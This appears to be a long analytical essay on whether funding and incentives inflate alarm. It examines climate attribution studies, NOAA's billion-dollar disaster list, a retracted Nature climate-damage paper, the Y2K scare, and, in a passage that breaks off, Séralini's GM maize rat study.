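Suppose the hottest day of the year in some city averages 36 °C now and would have averaged 34 °C without warming. Individual years follow a bell curve around the average, with about two-thirds within 2 °C of it. The chance that a year's hottest day passes 38 °C is then about 16% today and 2.3% without warming, so warming has made such a day about seven times as likely. For a day above 42 °C, the chances are 0.13% and 0.003%, so warming has made it about 43 times as likely. The same 2 °C of warming therefore produces a ratio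 about six times as large for the rarer day.

World Weather Attribution (WWA), an international group of scientists that specialises in rapid studies, examined the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. Within 11 days it reported that climate change had made the heatwave at least 150 times more likely and 2 °C hotter. Both numbers describe the same effect, but the first sounds far more alarming.

In 2021 the IPCC concluded, with at least high confidence, that extreme heat had become more frequent and intense, mainly because of human activity, and that heavy rain had increased over most of the land with good enough records. It was much less sure about other extremes. *Scientific integrity and U.S. "Billion Dollar Disasters"* (Pielke, 2024) lists river floods, drought, wildfire weather, tropical cyclones, hail and severe wind storms among the hazards for which the IPCC had only low confidence that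 a climate signal had emerged.

That is a demanding test, because a signal emerges only when it rises clearly above natural variability. The category of heavy rain and the floods it directly causes also fails, although the IPCC is confident that heavy rain has increased, so failing the test doesn't mean that warming has no effect. Even so, the contrast with the numbers that attribution studies report with confidence is awkward. Kate Marvel, a NASA climate scientist, told a National Academies committee that she had struggled to explain this contrast to the public.

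The committee's report, summarised in the National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026), ranks the evidence much as the IPCC does. Confidence is highest for studies of heat, cold and large-scale heavy rain, and lowest for thunderstorms and tornadoes. Eos' *We're getting better at knowing when climate change is to blame* reports that the committee had low confidence in linking any particular hurricane or wildfire to climate change.

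### Which disasters get studied

Researchers found that climate change had made three-quarters of the extremes mapped in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* stronger or more likely. Patrick Brown, in *Do Climate Attribution Studies Tell the Full Story?*, notes that they found the opposite for only 9%, and argues that neither figure measures how climate change is affecting the weather. Brown is a climate scientist at the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank that favours technological solutions.

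His best evidence is a simulation of drought in one climate model. Warming made once-in-50-year droughts about 1% weaker on average, but 18% stronger in the places where such droughts struck during the simulated century. Droughts happen more often where warming has made them more likely, so researchers who study only the droughts that happen will get a lopsided sample without meaning to.

Brown also thinks researchers choose events they expect to show an effect. He counts 205 studies of extreme heat and 57 of extreme winter weather. Scientists at World Weather Attribution (WWA) reply on PreventionWeb that the expected influence of climate change is explicitly not one of their criteria. According to WWA's *FAQs*, they look first at how many people an event affected, how much damage it did and whether a government declared an emergency, and then at whether they have the staff and data to study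 it. They occasionally find that climate change did not make an event worse, and they publish those results too.

This is a reasonable answer to the accusation of cherry-picking, but it doesn't address the problem shown by the drought simulation, which would apply even if WWA chose events only by the damage they did. Brown's argument is about the tally, though, and a single study can be right even if the collection is unrepresentative.

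WWA publishes before peer review because a journal would take months or years, and by then the public has moved on and people have decided how to rebuild. About a quarter of its studies later appear in journals, and WWA says that peer review has never changed the main findings of those studies. That is reassuring, but it covers only the studies that WWA submitted and journals accepted. The National Academies committee recommended that programmes producing rapid studies have their work reviewed periodically.

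The choice of data is a more serious problem. In *Behind the Curtain*, Pielke describes WWA's study of the 2024 floods in Nepal, which used one rainfall dataset twice, once from 1950 and once from 1979. The longer version showed no trend, while the shorter one showed a large increase. Of the two other datasets, one showed an increase and one a decrease, so the shorter version shifted the overall result towards an increase. On that version alone, a downpour that came once in 100 years before industrialisation would now come about every five years. Yet in a Mediterranean study the year before, WWA had set aside a dataset because it began only in 1979, and relied on a longer one that did show a trend.

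WWA disclosed what it had done in Nepal and said it included both versions to show that the trend depended on the starting date. Its final estimates also combine the records with climate models, although Pielke says WWA uses the trend in the records to decide which model runs to keep. WWA tells readers not to take a statistically insignificant result as evidence that climate change had no influence. Short records can hide real changes, so this advice is correct, but it also means that researchers who expect an effect will seldom have to abandon that expectation. Pielke calls the whole field pseudoscience, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence on heat. His criticism is much stronger for rainfall in places with short or conflicting records.

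### More to destroy

In the late 1990s the US weather agency, NOAA, began publishing a list of weather disasters that each cost more than $1 billion. Climate Central (2025), a nonprofit that now runs the list, counts about three such disasters a year in the 1980s and 19 a year over the past decade. Their annual cost, adjusted for inflation, rose from $22.6 billion in the 1980s to $153.2 billion in 2020–2024.

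Storm losses would have risen even if the weather had stayed the same, because Americans have put more buildings, and more expensive ones, in the path of storms. Researchers correct for this by normalisation, which scales up a past loss for inflation and for the growth in population and wealth since then. NOAA put the damage from Hurricane Andrew, which hit Florida in 1992, at $58.9 billion in 2023 dollars. The normalised figure is $119.9 billion, almost exactly what the insurer Swiss Re expected a repeat of the storm to cost in 2022.

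NOAA adjusted its national list only for inflation. The fixed $1 billion threshold also pushes up the count, since a storm that did $600 million of damage in 1985 might do more than $1 billion in the same town today because the town is richer.

Pielke complained in a 2024 paper that nobody outside NOAA could check the list. He compared two versions he happened to have downloaded and found that the agency had added ten past events and deleted three without explanation. Insured losses from Hurricane Idalia in 2023 came to about $310 million by mid-November. NOAA estimated the total cost at $3.6 billion, nearly 12 times as much, although its own hurricane centre had traditionally estimated total costs by doubling insured losses.

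He also objected to what officials said about the list. NOAA's administrator presented the 2022 figures as a sign that climate change was making destructive events more frequent and more intense. That went further than the scientist who ran the list, Adam Smith, who had acknowledged with a co-author in 2013 that the upward trend shrank greatly after normalisation.

Smith replied in Revkin's *NOAA responds to peer reviewed critique* that NOAA was working to include data on how many people and buildings were exposed. He also said that Pielke's paper contained several misunderstandings, but he did not list them.

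One of Pielke's own statistics is weak. He calculated that the average loss per disaster, as a share of the economy, had fallen by about 80% since 1980. *Roger Pielke Jr.'s Appallingly Bad Analysis of Billion Dollar Disasters* (Fix, 2025) attacks this claim. The US economy has roughly tripled in that time, so a billion-dollar storm is now about a third as large relative to the economy. The average was bound to fall as more of these relatively small storms were counted, and Pielke concedes that they explain part of the drop.

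Pielke's better evidence comes from a separate database, in which total weather losses did not grow as a share of the economy between 1990 and 2019. But that period leaves out the expensive years since. On NOAA's list, annual costs rose almost sevenfold between the 1980s and 2020–2024, while the economy grew less than threefold. The rise beyond economic growth could come from building in exposed places, more storms crossing the list's threshold, NOAA's undocumented adjustments or worse weather. Normalised losses can mislead in the other direction, because better building codes might hide the effect of a worsening climate. He is right that people should use weather records rather than losses to judge whether storms are changing.

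NOAA announced on 8 May 2025 that it would stop updating the list (*Billion Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters*, 2025). It called the past reports "authoritative", and CBS News' *NOAA ending its "billion-dollar disasters" database* quoted its reasons as changing priorities, legal mandates and staffing. Smith had left in April, voluntarily but after pressure to stop work on the list, according to an interview reported by Carrier Management (2025). Pielke had asked NOAA to document its changes, archive every version and submit to outside review each year, but the government dropped the list instead. Climate Central revived it that October, with Smith in charge and the methods unchanged.

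### An exchange rate in Uzbekistan

In April 2024 *Nature* published "The economic commitment of climate change", by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. They projected that climate change would make world income 19% lower by 2049 than it would otherwise be, a loss of $38 trillion a year. Under RCP8.5, the projected loss reached 62% by 2100, about three times as large as similar earlier estimates, according to Retraction Watch (2025).

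Many earlier researchers had compared economic growth with the weather country by country. Kotz and his co-authors divided each country into about 20 regions on average, which gave them roughly ten times as much data. But the figures for Uzbekistan from 1995 to 1999 were wrong. According to the Potsdam Institute's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025), they had been converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that reflect local prices. The later figures came from another source, so the Uzbek economy appeared to jump between 1999 and 2000.

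Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang found the problem and reported it in *Nature* in August 2025. When they left out Uzbekistan, the projected loss for 2100 fell from 62% to 23%, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Top Journal Retracts Study Predicting Catastrophic Climate Toll*. Hsiang, who had co-written one of the best-known earlier studies of economic damage, said most people had long considered even 20% "an insanely large number".

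A second critique, by Schötz (2025) in *Matters Arising*, concerned the margin of error. Kotz and his co-authors had treated regions of the same country as independent, but their economies rise and fall together. After accounting for climate, Schötz found an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of one country. With that correlation, 20 regions provide only about as much information about a national average as one and a half independent regions. When he corrected for this, the effect of average temperature was no longer statistically significant. In his corrected analysis, damage under high and low emissions could not be distinguished before 2100, whereas the original paper had put that date at 2049.

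The authors posted a revised analysis, with the changes summarised in the Potsdam Institute's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) and its later answers to questions:

| Mid-century result | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of world income | 19% | 17% |
| Likely range | 11–29% | 6–31% |
| Annual damage | $38 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Damage compared with the cost of limiting warming to 2 °C | 6 times | 5 times |

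The central estimate barely changed, but the revision also added a control for long-term economic trends and removed growth rates that spanned two data sources, in addition to correcting the Uzbek figures. So the 17% doesn't show that the original error had little effect, and it has no bearing on the 62% estimate for 2100.

The margin of error remains in dispute. The authors now allow for correlations between regions up to 500 kilometres apart, arguing that these fade with distance. In Schötz's figures, correlations fade across borders, but within a country, regions more than 1,000 kilometres apart are as closely correlated as nearer ones. He told Retraction Watch that the revision had not resolved his objection.

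*Nature* decided the changes were too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. In the Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), they took full responsibility, thanked all four critics by name and promised to resubmit.

By then the Network for Greening the Financial System had based its updated damage estimates on the paper, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*. The network is a forum of central banks and supervisors, and its climate scenarios are used to test banks. The paper's estimate was three times the usual size, which should have made the network more cautious. A bank-policy analyst named Hopper, quoted by AEI, the think tank where Pielke is a fellow, asked why the network would rely on a single paper when economists disagreed so widely. He said he had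 also sent his objections to the lead author and to *Nature*'s editors.

### A paper shaped for *Nature*

Brown, the critic of attribution studies, had used one of his own papers as an example of bias. On 30 August 2023, he and seven co-authors reported in *Nature* that warming had made days of extreme wildfire growth in California 25% more frequent on average. Six days later, he published *I Left Out the Full Truth* in The Free Press. He wrote that he had deliberately left out other causes, such as poor forest management and the people who start most fires, because they would spoil the story the editors wanted. He had also measured the change in the risk of extreme growth instead of the extra acres burned, because measuring changes in risk usually produces bigger numbers.

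Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, answered that the journal had no preferred narrative and accused Brown of "poor research practices". She said that reviewers had raised the missing factors and that Brown's team had argued against including them. In the exchange, which McSweeney and colleagues quote, the team defended studying warming alone as a "cleaner but more narrow question". Skipper also pointed to recent *Nature* papers that did not fit the alleged pattern, including one that found marine heatwaves often had little effect on bottom-dwelling fish.

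In the Breakthrough Institute's *Correcting the Record Regarding My Essay in The Free Press*, Brown replied that the reviewers had asked whether other factors might distort his estimate of the effect of warming, but had not asked him to project those factors into the future. The comments he reproduces mostly support this reading. But he also wrote that nobody at the journal had pressed him, and that he couldn't be certain it would have refused a broader paper. Because he never submitted the broader version, his account is better evidence of his own motives than of the editors'. He still stands by the paper's results, and the paper stated that it held the other factors constant.

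The reward Brown described was publication in a famous journal and the career that comes with it. He mentioned grants only as a result of being well known. His account is close to Curry's view of academic incentives, but quite far from the accusation that funders pay for alarming results. By then, Brown had also left academia for a think tank that had long argued for adapting to climate change, where his essay was unlikely to hurt him.

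### Where the money came in

The Kotz paper failed because of errors in data and statistics. The problem with Brown's paper and with NOAA's statements about its list is framing, and selection skews the tally of attribution studies. All of these problems can be explained without the funders' influence, though some of the funders did have a preference.

WWA says it receives money from the Grantham Foundation, the European Climate Foundation and the Bezos Earth Fund, all of which support action on climate change. InfluenceWatch's *World Weather Attribution (WWA)*, a hostile profile, cites a report that the Bezos fund gave WWA $10 million in 2022. WWA co-founder Friederike Otto has said that attribution makes it possible to hold countries and companies to account. The funders and the scientists want the same thing, so the money may have gone to people who already held these views. It could still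 tilt the field by paying for more studies of this kind.

The Bezos fund also helped pay for the National Academies report, along with two federal agencies and other donors, and Pielke objected that the committee included someone from WWA. But the committee expressed low confidence in studies of single hurricanes and asked for more peer review of rapid studies, and neither position favors WWA. It also called for more studies that apply several methods to the same event. Such studies by groups with different funders could show whether WWA's estimates tend to be too high.

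Climate Central's study of recent hurricanes is a more suspicious case. The researchers announced that climate change had strengthened the winds of every Atlantic hurricane in 2024, but their main result counted only the effect of warmer seas. According to Brown, allowing for changes in the atmosphere that weaken hurricanes cut the effect by more than a third, and the abstract did not mention this. The Bezos fund and two other foundations with similar aims paid for the work. The omission suited the funders' aims, but it also made the study more newsworthy.

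The Potsdam Institute's core budget paid for most of the research time on the economic paper, and no funder's preference explains a wrong exchange rate. Schötz, who wrote one of the two critiques, also works at the institute. A conflict of interest is easier to see in how the central banks came to use the paper, because philanthropy partly funded the institute's work on the banks' scenarios.

The disaster list now also depends on donations. At NOAA, Smith was a government employee whose salary did not obviously depend on the number of disasters. Climate Central raises money partly by pointing to its media coverage, and one fundraising email cited the attention its work had received before Hurricanes Helene and Milton made landfall. By dropping the list, the government left it to an organisation with a stronger financial reason to make the numbers look alarming.

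## Was the Y2K alarm inflated by those paid to fix it?

Through the 1990s, programmers and consultants warned that computers would fail when the year changed from 1999 to 2000. Their alarm is much easier to test than a climate projection, because most of their forecasts could be checked within weeks of the date change and because some countries and firms prepared much more than others. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars, some of it with firms that had issued the warnings. Very little went seriously wrong. Many people concluded that the firms selling repairs had invented the danger, while the people who had done the repairs said the lack of serious failures proved that their work had succeeded.

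### Two missing digits

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s stored years as two digits because storage was expensive and they didn't expect their programs to last until 2000. Any calculation that crossed the century could then go wrong. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, gives an example from the payroll software of Berlin's German Opera, which used children's ages to decide who got a family subsidy. A child born in 1995 turned 5 in 2000, but with two-digit years the software calculated 00 − 95 = −95. It evidently dropped the minus sign, because it treated the child as 95 years old and refused the parents their subsidy.

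This fault was well understood in the mainframe programs that ran payrolls, pensions and bank accounts. Fear grew much greater when people realised that embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, factory machines and oil platforms, also kept track of dates. By 1996 the world had about 7 billion embedded systems, and owners often had to replace faulty ones because they couldn't be repaired. In 1998 a British government campaign said that around 5% of embedded systems failed tests, as did between 50% and 80% of the more sophisticated ones. If enough of them stopped at once, failures in power, telephones and transport might cause one another.

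The Australian economist John Quiggin thought the warnings about embedded chips were the weakest part of the story. His paper *The Y2K scare* (2005) points out that changing the battery in a device with such a chip would reset its date, so a device that depended on the date would already have failed. Test results mostly supported him. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reports that projections in late 1998 and early 1999 put the failure rate for embedded chips at 2–3%. By the last quarter of 1999, testing pointed to a rate of 0.001%. By that estimate, the earlier projections were at least 2,000 times too high.

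Some industrial equipment was more vulnerable than that average suggests. The food company Kraft tested 832 factory controllers and found that 83 used dates. About 4% of those, or roughly three controllers, had a fault. A failed controller would have forced Kraft to stop a production line, so the faults were worth finding, but they were far less serious than a collapse of industrial society.

### Who counted the money

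The usual spending figures are rough, and several came from firms that sold research or advice about computers:

| Estimate | Where | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | world | a *Newsweek* journalist |
| $320 billion | world | International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm |
| $300 billion | world | Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm |
| $150–225 billion | United States | Gartner |
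| $134 billion | United States | IDC |
| $100 billion | United States | US Commerce Department |
| £20 billion | United Kingdom | not stated |
| A$12 billion | Australia | Australian government |

Goodwin's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* gives the British figure without naming its source. Robin Guenier tries to make it plausible in *Y2K aftermath*. He ran Taskforce 2000, which was set up to alert British businesses to the problem, and he says the country's 100 largest businesses spent an average of £20 million a year each. That makes £6 billion over three years, so everyone else would have spent more than two-thirds of the total. Quiggin doubts the Australian figure because the federal government, which was more thorough than most, spent only A$544 million.

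Much of this money also bought new computers and software that organisations would soon have needed anyway. The totals therefore overstate both what the bug cost and what anyone could have wasted on it.

### The case for waiting

Quiggin published two newspaper articles in 1999 predicting that little would happen. He thinks most organisations should have followed a policy of "fix on failure", leaving programs alone and repairing them only if they broke. He would still have made advance repairs to critical systems that have to run without interruption, such as an aircraft's navigation computer.

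His best-known evidence is Italy, whose official Y2K committee first met in February 1999. Late that year, the committee's head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Yet Italy got through the new year about as smoothly as the countries that had been warning it. Small firms and schools in English-speaking countries had often done nothing to prepare, and few had trouble when they reopened in January.

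Quiggin also argues that managers could have foreseen this. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting systems had to handle 2000 dates early. Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Quiggin knew of no failures of critical systems in 1999, so the same ratio implied none in 2000. He concludes that the evidence justified changing course early in 1999 and was decisive by mid-year.

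The argument is clever but slightly too simple. Many large companies had aimed to finish their repairs by December 1998, so their smooth 1999 is weak evidence of what unrepaired systems would have done. Only the organisations that had not prepared provide a real test, and Quiggin does not say how many there were. There were also some failures. In the last week of 1999, card machines that checked four working days ahead began rejecting customers' cards across Britain, and retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales.

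Changing course in 1999 would also have saved less than the headline totals suggest, because most of the American money had already been spent by the time Quiggin's evidence was available. IDC estimated American spending that year at $34 billion, about a quarter of its $134 billion total.

### What did go wrong

The Senate committee listed well over a hundred failures around the world, though it could not verify each one. Most were trivial. Slot machines shut down in Delaware, and a South Korean court summoned people to appear in January 1900.

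The most serious harm on record happened at a hospital in Sheffield, England, whose software estimated the chance that a pregnant woman's baby had Down's syndrome. The chance rises with the mother's age, and from January 2000 the program calculated women's ages wrongly. According to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, 150 women got wrong results. Most were over 35, and the hospital had told them their risk was low when it was high. Four of the women gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two had late abortions.

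Staff had noticed odd results but put them down to a different mix of patients, and the error lasted from 4 January to 24 May. Fix on failure works only if somebody notices the failure. Quiggin's exception for systems that must run continuously would probably not have covered this screening program, which could stop for a day without hurting anybody. It was dangerous because it kept running and producing wrong results.

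Engineers also found faults beforehand. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear operator set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. When Chrysler did the same at a car plant in 1997, the security system locked everyone in or out. Bell Atlantic, an American telephone company that spent close to $400 million, told Nextgov (1999) that its tests had uncovered serious problems. Most of these stories come from people who had ordered or sold the repairs, and the stories tend to leave out how long the faults would have taken to fix in January. But turning a clock forward is a fair test, and its results don't depend on a consultant's opinion.

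Defenders of the work have also inflated some of the failures. Goodwin writes that safety systems failed at ten nuclear power stations, and Thomas lists 15 reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. The Senate's list covers the same countries but includes no shutdowns. It records a drop in output in Ukraine and mostly minor faults elsewhere, with the American ones in systems unrelated to safety. Goodwin cites the temporary loss of US intelligence satellites as proof that the bug was real, but Thomas writes that the Pentagon caused that outage with a botched Y2K repair.

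### A disaster that doesn't happen

John Koskinen, who co-ordinated the American effort for the White House, said in a January 2000 interview that the quiet changeover showed that the repairs had worked, not that the problem had been minor (USINFO, *What Happened to Y2K?*, 2000). He may have been right, but the night would have been just as quiet if there had never been much to repair. This is the prevention paradox again, though the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose had used that phrase to mean that a measure can do great good across a population while offering little to each person who takes part.

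Comparing countries is a fair test because those giving the warnings expected the least prepared countries to suffer most. In September 1999 the Senate committee was especially worried about breakdowns in Italy, Russia and China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. When a UN-backed centre predicted shortly before the date that disruption would be limited, an analyst at a technology advisory firm told Computerworld it was "ridiculous" to think that Italy and Spain were suddenly ready.

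Italy's failures were much like those in other countries. Court computers broke down in Naples and Venice, a court in Bari lost its 1999 data, and 20 small towns reported problems. This is strong evidence against the forecasts, but it is less clear that it shows the repairs were unnecessary, because Italy had done more to prepare than its critics thought.

After the event, many people claimed that the Italian government had spent just £1.6 million. Gartner replied, in Goodwin's article, that this was only the cost of running the co-ordination office. IDC estimated that Italy's government and businesses spent $2.5 billion in 1999 alone, or about $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. The full gap was probably wider, since the Americans had started years earlier. But Italy still did perhaps half as much as the United States, or less, so its experience is not evidence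 of what happens when a rich country does nothing.

The unprepared also benefited from other people's repairs. A company in Milan that used the same software as one in Chicago could install the same corrected version, and multinationals fixed their plants wherever those were. Thomas adds that automated tools cut the price of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code to a few pennies, which let latecomers catch up. But Young (2000), who managed Y2K projects in the United States, recalls in *Reflection on Y2K* that contractors charged more the longer a firm waited, and that the tools usually fell short of what their makers promised.

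Quiggin has a good answer to the argument about borrowed repairs. If the danger lay in countless individual devices that each needed checking, work done in Chicago couldn't have protected Milan. If it did protect Milan, Australia could have waited and borrowed the repairs too. Waiting works as advice to a medium-sized country, but not every country could have waited, because somebody had to write the corrections first.

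Other defenders say that the unprepared countries had fewer computers that could fail. That is reasonable for Gambia but not for Italy, and Quiggin notes that countries with older machines should have had more of the faulty code. A better objection is that many failures went unreported. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the official international website, although news services had found some in those countries. Firms also had no reason to publicize their mistakes. But since a country can't conceal a blackout, any hidden failures must have been small.

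The Senate's documents allow a rough comparison of forecasts with outcomes. The committee's earlier report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (February 1999), gives Gartner's predictions for four groups of countries. Gartner expected at least one failure in a critical system at 15% of companies and government agencies in the best-prepared group, which included Britain, and at 33% in the next group, which included France and Italy. Surveys afterwards found computer failures of some kind at about 5% of private firms in Britain, and malfunctions at more than 15% of small businesses in France.

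These surveys may not have asked the same questions, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the better arguments on both sides. The less prepared country seems to have had more failures, so preparation probably did some good. But in both countries failures were less than half as common as Gartner had predicted, even though the surveys apparently counted minor ones too. The French failures also caused no recorded lasting damage.

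The evidence from Italy and France therefore bears mainly on the extra amount that the most anxious countries spent, which seems to have achieved little. It bears much less on the rest of the spending, which went into mainframe programs at banks, telephone companies and large retailers. In a reply to readers of *Y2K*, his essay for the 25th anniversary, Quiggin accepted that the repairs had been a success for large organisations with critical systems that relied on dates. He still thinks the same approach wasted a great deal of time and money for others.

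Governments did little to settle the matter. Australia's official review was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. The Senate committee judged that the American spending had been necessary, but it had been urging people to prepare for nearly two years, and it relied on what witnesses had told it in 1998 and early 1999. Their testimony can justify starting the work but not continuing at the same pace after the chip tests came back.

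### What the sellers did

The sellers did exaggerate. Thomas, who led the international Y2K services of Deloitte & Touche's consulting group for several years, says that suppliers and consultants overstated the threat partly to sell equipment and services. Consultants often recommended replacing systems that could have been repaired, because replacement was more profitable. Some suppliers' conduct was closer to fraud than to exaggeration, because they refused to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock so that customers would have to buy a new model.

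The forecasts deserved suspicion too. Forrester, another research firm, predicted serious failures in critical systems at 300 of the world's largest corporations, according to Archives of IT. The Senate committee noted in February 1999 that consultants' models were hard to verify because the consultants would not reveal their clients' data. It said it treated their forecasts with some scepticism, but it printed them anyway. One table put the cost of repairing American software at $187,921,430,000, although nobody could have known it that precisely.

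But Quiggin mostly doesn't blame the sellers, though he would have had good reason to. He finds that they "merely amplified and took advantage of" an existing worry and did little lobbying. Government bodies and auditors also spread the warning. Thomas thinks some people exaggerated because they believed nobody would act otherwise, a motive that doesn't depend on being paid.

Insurers had the opposite incentive, because a company that thought the danger was small could profit by selling cover against it. Guenier says they could have made a lot of money, but none would sell cover except on nearly impossible terms. Their reluctance suggests that the fear extended well beyond people who profited from it. It doesn't show that insurers expected a disaster, though, because they dislike any risk that might make all their customers claim on the same day.

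### Why managers bought so much

Quiggin puts more weight on the incentives of the managers who bought the repairs. A manager who chose to fix on failure would get little credit if all went well and heavy blame if it didn't. A manager who repaired everything in advance was safe either way, since a quiet January would look like the result of good work.

An invented example shows how far this can push a decision. Suppose that repairing everything costs a firm 10 and prevents all failures. Fixing on failure costs 1 if the faults are minor and 100 if they are serious, and there is a 5% chance that they are serious. The manager gains a little credit for saving money but loses far more if the firm breaks down.

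| | Minor faults (95%) | Serious faults (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the firm: repair everything | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost to the firm: fix on failure | 1 | 100 | 5.95 |
| Manager's reward: repair everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Manager's reward: fix on failure | +1 | −50 | −1.55 |

Fix on failure saves the firm about 4 on average, but the manager is better off repairing everything. Full repair is worthwhile for the firm only if the chance of serious faults is above about 9%, while for the manager the threshold is about 2%. Between those thresholds, a sensible manager who believes none of the hype will still spend more than is best for the firm.

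Sellers can make this worse by raising the apparent risk. If a consultant persuades the firm that the chance is 15%, fix on failure seems to cost it 15.85 on average, and full repair looks worth the money to the owners as well. Sellers' claims and fear of blame can therefore both push a firm toward full repair, but fear of blame is enough by itself. Butos and McQuade describe a similar fear among climate scientists, who supposedly find it safer to be wrong in company than alone, although Y2K managers were spending money on the danger rather than receiving it.

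There is some direct evidence that managers thought this way. Young reports that some companies took the problem seriously only when directors learned that they could be personally liable for damages. He describes the work as "all guts, no glory if we succeeded, and all blame had we failed". Guenier knew of no major organisation that cut back its project as it learned more, and he offered this as proof that the uncertainty lasted to the end. But the estimated failure rate for embedded chips had fallen sharply by late 1999, so some organisations should have cut back if they were responding to the evidence.

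Quiggin thinks lawsuits made the fear of blame strongest in the United States and other English-speaking countries, and that this largely confined the panic to them. This part of his theory is weaker. According to the Senate committee, some analysts believed that Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per person as the United States, and neither has an American-style system of litigation. Managers there may have feared their auditors instead. Thomas says that by 1997 most audit firms had warned clients that they might not approve the accounts of a company whose critical systems had not passed a Y2K check.

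## What became of activist-funded research on genetically modified crops?

Unlike the firms that exaggerated the Y2K danger while selling repairs, most opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops, whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory, have nothing to sell. But some of them pay for research into the harm they suspect, as do supermarkets that offer food without GM ingredients. Such money funded a frightening paper published in *Food and Chemical Toxicology* in September 2012. In it, Gilles-Éric Séralini, a molecular biologist at the University of Caen in France, reported that rats fed a widely grown GM maize developed more tumours and died sooner than other rats. Newspapers printed photographs of the swollen animals, and the French prime minister said that France would press for a European ban if other scientists confirmed the danger.

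### Two hundred rats

Monsanto, an American seed and chemical company, designed NK603 maize to survive Roundup, the company's own weedkiller. Before regulators approved the maize, Monsanto had fed it to rats for 90 days. Séralini had sat on the French committee that assessed NK603 and thought 90 days was too short. His team used the same strain of rat but ran the experiment for two years, which is most of a rat's life.

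Séralini, Clair and colleagues (2014) describe the design in *Republished study*, a later version of the paper. They divided 100 male and 100 female rats into 20 single-sex groups of ten. In each sex, three groups ate NK603 grown without Roundup, as 11, 22 or 33% of their diet. Three more ate the same amounts of NK603 sprayed with Roundup, and another three ate ordinary maize but drank water containing Roundup. The last group ate ordinary maize and drank plain water, and these ten rats were the only controls for the nine treated groups.

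The team reported two to three times as many deaths among treated females as among the controls. In some treated males, large tumours appeared up to 600 days earlier. That number sounds dramatic but depends on one animal, because only one control male developed a large tumour at all. Breast tumours in females attracted the most attention. By the end, 5 of the 10 control females had them, compared with these numbers in the treated groups:

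| Treatment (10 females per group) | Low dose | Middle dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| NK603, unsprayed | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| NK603, sprayed with Roundup | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Roundup in drinking water | 9 | 10 | 9 |

The strongest Roundup solution contained 45 million times as much glyphosate, the weedkiller's active ingredient, as the weakest, yet nine rats in each group had tumours. Séralini and colleagues suggested that Roundup disrupts hormones, an effect that can occur at tiny doses and need not increase with the dose. Hormone disruptors can behave this way, but a treatment with no effect would also result in similar numbers of rats with tumours at every dose.

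### Who paid, and on what terms

Séralini told French MPs in October 2012 that the study had cost €3.2 million, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 3* (2012). He had first asked the national agricultural research institute, INRA, which refused. He then approached associations, foundations and food retailers, including the supermarket chain Auchan. He said retailers wanted more open safety testing because French law had made them responsible for what they sold and because the mad cow scandal had hurt them.

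The 2012 paper thanked four backers. One was CRIIGEN, a Paris institute that campaigns for stricter testing of GM crops. Séralini chaired its scientific council, and CRIIGEN's president was a co-author. The others were the Charles Léopold Mayer foundation, the French research ministry and CERES, an association that supermarkets help fund. The paper nevertheless declared no conflict of interest.

The Genetic Literacy Project's *Organic industry and other funders behind Séralini's anti-GMO studies* (2015) puts the contribution from Auchan and Carrefour at more than €3.2 million. The Genetic Literacy Project promotes biotechnology, and its figure looks doubtful for this one study, because it would leave nothing for the other backers to have paid. The article also calls the two chains "organic food giants", though they are ordinary supermarkets. But the chains did have a commercial interest.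 Carrefour, for instance, had been labelling meat from animals raised without GM feed since 2010, and a scare about GM maize would make that label more valuable.

A researcher who suspected that genetically modified crops caused harm applied for public funding and was refused. The refusal counts against the claim that governments pay only for alarming results, but it is weak evidence either way because most applicants were refused. In the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 7111*, the research ministry explained that his application had probably gone to a 2007 competition that funded four projects, and that such competitions usually turned down about 80% of applicants.

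Séralini also controlled the publicity unusually tightly. He released the paper together with a book and a film. Nature reported that journalists who wanted to see the paper early had to sign an agreement not to discuss it with other scientists before publication. Anyone who broke the agreement might owe the cost of the study, which the document put at "several million euros". Reporters normally ask outside experts about a paper before writing about it, so the agreement ensured that the first articles appeared without outside criticism.

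Séralini's reason, according to Noisette (2012) in *Etude Séralini*, was that he feared pressure on the journal to drop the paper and felt answerable to his backers for some €3 million. Noisette writes for Inf'OGM, a French group that monitors GM crops and has little sympathy for Monsanto, but he was still not satisfied with Séralini's claim that the press alone had chosen to feature the tumour photographs, because Séralini had taken part in films that showed them.

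### Why ten rats were too few

If half of all untreated female rats get breast tumours, a group of ten will usually have four to six rats with tumours, but about 5.5% of the time it will have eight or more. With nine such groups, the chance that at least one reaches eight is about 40%, even if the treatment does nothing. In a group of 50 rats, the equivalent result, 40 or more with tumours, would occur by chance only about once in 84,000 tries.

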